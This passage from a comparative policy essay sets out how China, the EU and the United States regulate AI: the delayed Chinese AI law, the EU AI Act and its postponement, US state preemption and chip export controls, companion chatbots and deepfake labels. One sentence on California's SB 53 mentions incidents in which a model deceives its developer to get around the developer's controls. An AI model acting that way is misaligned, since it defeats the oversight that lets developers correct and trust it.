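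Zhang argues that much of the effect of China's AI rules comes from what they signal. Chinese regulators and judges have wide discretion and answer to superiors, so they watch closely for changes in policy. Because agencies often contradict each other, a regulation that seven of them had to agree on is more believable than a speech by one official. Investors who read the final text in July 2023 learned that the fines had been removed and that officials around the country would probably go easy on AI start-ups. Zhang compares this with the earlier e-commerce law, whose first draft had eight provisions on protecting data. Most were removed after technology companies lobbied against them, and investors took the milder law as encouragement. She accepts that the signal from the 2023 rules is weaker in the long run because they are only interim.

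The cycle theory implies that when Chinese leaders think the country is weak, they will give up some control of political speech, while Zhang expects them to lighten only the commercial burdens. The 2023 rules fit Zhang's account better, because the political bans grew while nearly everything else shrank. In the same months, regulators made filing close to a licensing requirement.

They also differ on how Beijing will treat business when it feels strong. Singer and Sheehan would expect new burdens on companies, including ones unrelated to politics. Zhang would expect leniency to continue until a harm becomes too obvious to ignore. The human-like AI rules fit the cycle theory better, because the ban on virtual partners for minors had little to do with politics and no scandal in China had forced it. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translated a commentary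 by Chen He, a compliance manager at a securities firm, who thought the draft's burdens were very high and expected AI companies to object together. Regulators later relaxed some clauses but also added the ban.

The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is also hard to describe as lenient toward industry. Zhang treats it as an episode that taught officials the downsides of harsh regulation, so her account also has to allow for change over time. The evidence so far suggests that control of political speech stays fairly constant, which Zhang explains better, while the treatment of companies varies, which Singer and Sheehan explain better.

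A serious AI accident during a slump would test the two accounts against each other. Zhang expects the government to act decisively once a danger is plain, because failing to do so would damage its legitimacy, but worries that by then it may be too late to undo the harm. The cycle theory would predict more hesitation.

### The delayed AI law

Beijing put off its comprehensive AI law during the same push for growth that softened the 2023 rules. Singer and Sheehan report that it chose to adjust its existing rules step by step instead. Agencies can rewrite an interim measure fairly quickly if it hurts companies. Zhang points out that a law from the national legislature involves more powerful groups and is harder to reverse. That makes it risky for a government that may need to change course.

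A full law would also have to deal with disputes that the 2023 rules avoid. Those rules require companies to respect copyright, for example, but don't specify whether training a model on a newspaper's articles infringes it. A rule in the newspaper's favour could be expensive for every developer in China. The law could also cover more of the economy. Sun and Zeng note that a model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, did not seem to be limited to services for the public. A statute written that way might cover the steelworks' crack detector.

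In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, and in July Jiang called for speeding up the law itself. Caixin reported that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, another NDRC official, said work would speed up on a "basic, comprehensive" law, along with narrower laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Scholars at Zhejiang University published their own proposed text in October.

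The legislature has meanwhile addressed AI piecemeal. In August it reviewed changes to the road safety law that include a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of the session. On 6 November, three days after Wang's promise, its standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, the Antarctic, water and public-interest lawsuits. The only AI item in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of those votes was the agreement setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization.

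The calls for speed in July and November came from the NDRC, the planning ministry whose main job is growth, and not from the CAC. That makes a law meant mainly to restrain the industry less likely. But Jiang also said in July that China must respond to AI's effects on the economy and jobs, so even the NDRC now has reasons to want some limits.

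## How Western motives compare

The wish for growth has softened AI rules in the West as well as in China. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the most demanding part of its detailed AI law. In the United States, where Congress has never passed a general AI law, President Trump has been trying since December 2025 to override state AI laws.

### The European Union: rights, safety and a single market

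The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its stated purposes, set out in Article 1, are to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation.

The EU's AI Act lists the market first among its purposes partly for a legal reason, so the order doesn't show what lawmakers cared about most. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Act rests mainly on the power to harmonise rules between member states. Without an EU-wide law, a German company selling hiring software might face 27 sets of requirements.

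The EU's Act sorts AI systems by risk, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). It bans a few uses and puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. For some others, such as chatbots, it mostly requires disclosure that they are AI, and it leaves the rest unregulated. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because the Act lists its use as high-risk. Hiring is a listed use, so the maker of hiring software will have to manage risks, check the data for bias, allow for human oversight and show that the product complies before selling it.

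The EU regulates AI much as it regulates the safety of lifts. But concern for fundamental rights, in this case equal treatment, explains why hiring software is on its high-risk list better than product safety alone, because an unfair rejection doesn't physically injure anyone.

Chinese regulators look first at who can use an AI service, while European regulators look first at what it can do to a person. If a bank puts a chatbot on its website and uses AI internally to sort job applications, the two systems face different rules in each place. In China the chatbot probably needs a security assessment and a filing because anyone can use it, but the 2023 rules exempt the hiring system because the bank doesn't offer it to the public. China's privacy law does give job applicants some rights over automated decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, the chatbot mainly has to tell customers that it is AI,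 while the hiring system is classed as high-risk.

### Why Europe delayed its strictest duties

The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for regulated products. In July 2026 European Union lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

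The official reason was that Europe wasn't ready. Companies were supposed to rely on official technical standards, because the law presumes that a product complies if it follows them. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard had been published, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Many member states were also late to set up authorities to supervise companies.

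The lack of standards justifies a delay, but it doesn't explain the other changes in the Omnibus. Lawmakers also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, moved machinery to separate rules, and extended relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. The European Commission had promised in February 2025 to make the EU more competitive by cutting regulatory burdens. A briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) connects the Omnibus with that promise and with the Draghi report, an influential study of Europe's weak competitiveness. So the pursuit of growth limited the protection of individuals in Europe too.

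The Omnibus doesn't weaken the high-risk duties themselves, but it leaves people less protected until those duties apply, despite its drafters' claim that it doesn't reduce the level of protection. If biased software rejects someone for a job in early 2027, its maker won't yet be subject to any high-risk duties. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can also keep selling it without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

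Some critics wanted the EU to loosen the Act further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delay its requirements.

The rules a government tightens while loosening the rest are good evidence of its priorities. When Chinese regulators softened the generative AI rules in 2023, they also lengthened the list of banned political content. European lawmakers used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and also covers general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The drafters acknowledged that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and explained why they thought the interference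 was proportionate. The Chinese rules contain no comparable defence of their limits on political speech.

### The United States: beating China and overriding the states

In American AI policy, the president issues orders, federal agencies control exports and spending, and the states pass most of the laws that impose obligations on AI companies.

Trump's main aim is to win a technological contest. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he described a race with adversaries for AI supremacy and argued that companies can't win it under 50 different sets of state rules. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. European lawmakers also wanted to spare companies a patchwork of laws, but they imposed detailed duties in its place, while Trump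 wants few duties.

A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on indirect pressure. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws are "onerous", and other agencies to consider similar conditions on grants. The national law that Trump wants Congress to pass would leave some matters to the states, including child safety and what AI their own governments buy.

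A year later, no federal statute had overridden the state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The pressure may still have worked in Colorado, which in 2024 had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on giving people notice. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since the governor had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it.

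Congress may settle whether federal law overrides state AI laws. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November Trahan proposed making the federal standard a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). That makes a federal minimum more likely, but Trump could veto it.

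Much of what the FRONTIER Act covers is already law in California. Since January 2026, a state law called SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also report serious safety incidents. These include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. SB 53 doesn't force a company to hold back a dangerous model, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies it covers. Still, it imposes legal duties based on the fear of uncontrollable AI, which China has so far addressed mainly through guidance.

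National security motivates the strictest federal rules, which control what leaves the country. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, citing their military uses. Under the same rules, Americans need a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Since January 2025 the Treasury has restricted American investment in some Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies.

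These controls are open to bargaining. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a fairly powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25% of the revenue. The government would have no reason to ask for a share if it cared only about security. China's draft exemption for models that foreigners use over the internet is a similar compromise.

### The motives side by side

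The table covers the position in early December 2026.

| Motive and rule | Whom it protects | What triggers it | Who can challenge the regulator in court | What is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information control: China's 2023 generative AI rules | Mainly the Party, and to some extent users | Offering generative AI to the public; filing if the service could mobilise people | Unclear, because courts have differed on whether the CAC can be sued | Filing, political testing and removal of content |
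| User protection: China's human-like AI rules | Users, especially minors | Continuing emotional interaction | Also unclear | Duties since July 2026, with small fines |
| Keeping technology: China's order on Manus | The state's position against its rivals | A foreign company gaining control | Nobody | Meta had to give up Manus |
| Rights and safety: the EU's high-risk duties | People whom AI could injure or treat unfairly | A listed use, or a safety role in a product | Companies | Nothing before December 2027 |
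| Honesty: the EU's transparency duties | People who talk to AI or see what it makes | Direct contact with people, or AI-made content | Companies | Duties since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Competitiveness: Executive Order 14365 | AI companies | A state law that federal officials find too burdensome | States | Lawsuits and funding conditions, but no ruling against a state |
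| National security: US chip controls | America's military and technological lead | Exporting powerful chips | Exporters, on narrow grounds | Licences, fines and prosecutions |
| Catastrophic risk: California's SB 53 | The public | Training a model with more than a set amount of computing | Developers | Published safety plans and incident reports |

In the table, China and the West don't divide neatly on whom the rules protect. They divide more clearly on court challenges, though American export controls are hard to classify. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary procedure for suing an agency, so an exporter who sues usually has to argue that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

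European companies have more protection. If the European Commission fines the developer of a general-purpose model, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the fine, according to the Commission's *Article 101*. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must tell the developer what it has found and hear its response. National authorities will handle most other cases, and their fines must also be open to challenge in court, according to the copy of the AI Act in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to an authority.

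### The same AI companion in three places

China bars companies from offering an AI boyfriend to a 15-year-old girl, while the EU allows it but requires the company to tell her from the start that she is talking to AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the company can skip the notice if this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Commission wants companies to read that exception narrowly, but an app that advertises AI boyfriends might try to use it.

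The AI Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. To use that ban against the app, a regulator would have to show that the app distorts the girl's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, which is much harder than checking whether a notice appeared.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, falls between the two. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest taking a break. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. The company needs a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide by users of any age.

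The three governments had partly different reasons. The Commission describes the notice as a way to let people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust what they read, so its main concern is deception. California's legislators were responding to suicides by teenagers, including the Florida boy whose case Chinese experts also cited. On this subject, the Chinese rules are closer to California's than to Europe's.

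Chinese and California law differ more in their remedies than in the duties they impose. In China officials can impose a small fine, and a family that sued would generally have to prove that the company was at fault. In California a person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The Florida boy's mother had no such statute to use, so she sued Character.ai under ordinary liability law, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead.

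European regulators can also use older laws. In 2025 Italy's privacy authority fined the company behind Replika, a popular companion app, €5 million, partly because it had no adequate way to check users' ages. The authority had much the same concern about children as the CAC, but it acted under data protection law.

At least on paper, the Chinese system does the most of the three to keep the girl away from a virtual boyfriend. It is also the only one that forbids her chatbot to contradict the official version of history.

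### The same fake video

Suppose an advertising agency uses AI to make a realistic video of a finance minister announcing that a large bank is about to fail. China requires a visible label and a hidden one, and makes platforms check for them. The EU instead requires the company that made the AI tool to put a machine-readable mark in the video, and the agency to tell viewers clearly that it is a deepfake. The agency can't rely on the machine-readable mark, because viewers would need software to find it.

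A private person who makes the same video for fun has no duties under the AI Act. If the video is obviously satire, the agency can disclose that it is fake in a way that doesn't spoil the joke. AI-written text needs a label only if it informs the public about matters of public interest and nobody has reviewed it or taken editorial control. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-drafted article without a label once an editor has properly checked it. European lawmakers were willing to leave that judgement to editors they don't control.

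China gave companies more practical help than the EU did. Its final rules came out about six months before they took effect, and a technical standard showed companies how to comply. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the European Commission published its final guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the EU duties began. Under the Omnibus, companies whose tools were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

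No general federal law in the United States requires labels on AI-made content. Congress has directly addressed one harm with a 2025 law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The main American labeling law is again in California, and it requires large AI providers to put hidden labels in images, video and audio, with a start date of August 2026. Providers must also offer users a visible label, but users don't have to add it.

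California law requires hidden labels to contain the provider's name and a unique identifier, much like the Chinese ones. This similarity makes the Chinese label's design even weaker evidence that Chinese officials wanted to trace their critics.

A satirist's ability to challenge the state in court is a better guide. In 2024 Christopher Kohls published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of her voice. California then passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes, which required parodies to carry a prominent label. Kohls sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in 2025 as a violation of free speech. A Chinese satirist who imitated Xi Jinping's voice would have no realistic chance of winning a similar case.

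### Does China protect the state and the West the individual?

This contrast is popular, and it fits the satirist's case well. It fits many other rules badly.

Some Chinese rules, such as the ban on virtual partners for minors and the privacy law, protect individuals even when the state gains little. Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that had started requiring face scans from season-ticket holders. Chinese courts ordered the park to delete his facial and fingerprint data and pay him 1,038 yuan. The privacy law's protection is much weaker against the government, because the law lets cameras in public places collect images for public security.

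Western governments also protect themselves. The American chip controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China, and they give individuals no rights. The AI Act does not apply to systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. A European intelligence agency using such a system therefore has no duties under the Act, while a company that uses AI to sort job applications will have many.

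The most uncomfortable comparison for Americans concerns politics in chatbots. Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), told federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. A neutral rule would not normally single out one side's ideas. The White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

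The order still differs from the Chinese rules in important ways. It covers only what the government buys, and Trump wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A developer whose chatbot explains systemic racism sympathetically may lose a federal contract but can still sell the chatbot to everyone else. Developers can also meet part of the requirement by disclosing their instructions to the model. However, a company that trains one model for all its customers might change it for everyone to keep the government's business.

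In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, proposed going further, with a policy that would reach the private market. The FTC said that companies that distort a model's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons could be deceiving consumers, which is already illegal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the agency would be judging which answers are accurate enough. EFF (2026) argues that this would violate the First Amendment, exceed the agency's powers and let officials put improper pressure on developers.

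That objection is persuasive, because an agency that can punish a company for a politically slanted answer needs an official view of what an unslanted answer is, and the CAC's reviewers work from one. But the proposal was not yet in force, and the agency that proposed it chose to publish it and invite objections first. If it becomes final, companies can ask judges to block its enforcement.

Independent courts can force a government to explain itself, though companies may still lose, especially on national security. ByteDance lost its case over TikTok unanimously. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. An appeals court ruled that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply, even though no court could review the president's security decision itself. China gave Meta and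 Manus no reasons for its decision and no right of appeal.

A free press matters for protecting users as well as for politics. The Florida case became known around the world because the boy's mother could sue in open court and talk to reporters. China had no comparably publicised case when it wrote its companion rules. Perhaps no such death had occurred there, but Chinese censors also have the power to keep one out of the news. Regulators who learn about harms from foreign newspapers will miss those that happen only in China.

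The clearest difference is that neither the EU nor the United States requires chatbots in general to uphold official values. European lawmakers cite "Union values" when they ban practices such as social scoring, but those bans cover specific conduct. A chatbot in Paris can argue that the EU should be dissolved, and one in Texas can call the president a disgrace, without breaking any AI law. A chatbot in Shanghai that argued that the Communist Party should be dissolved would violate Article 4 of the 2023 rules.
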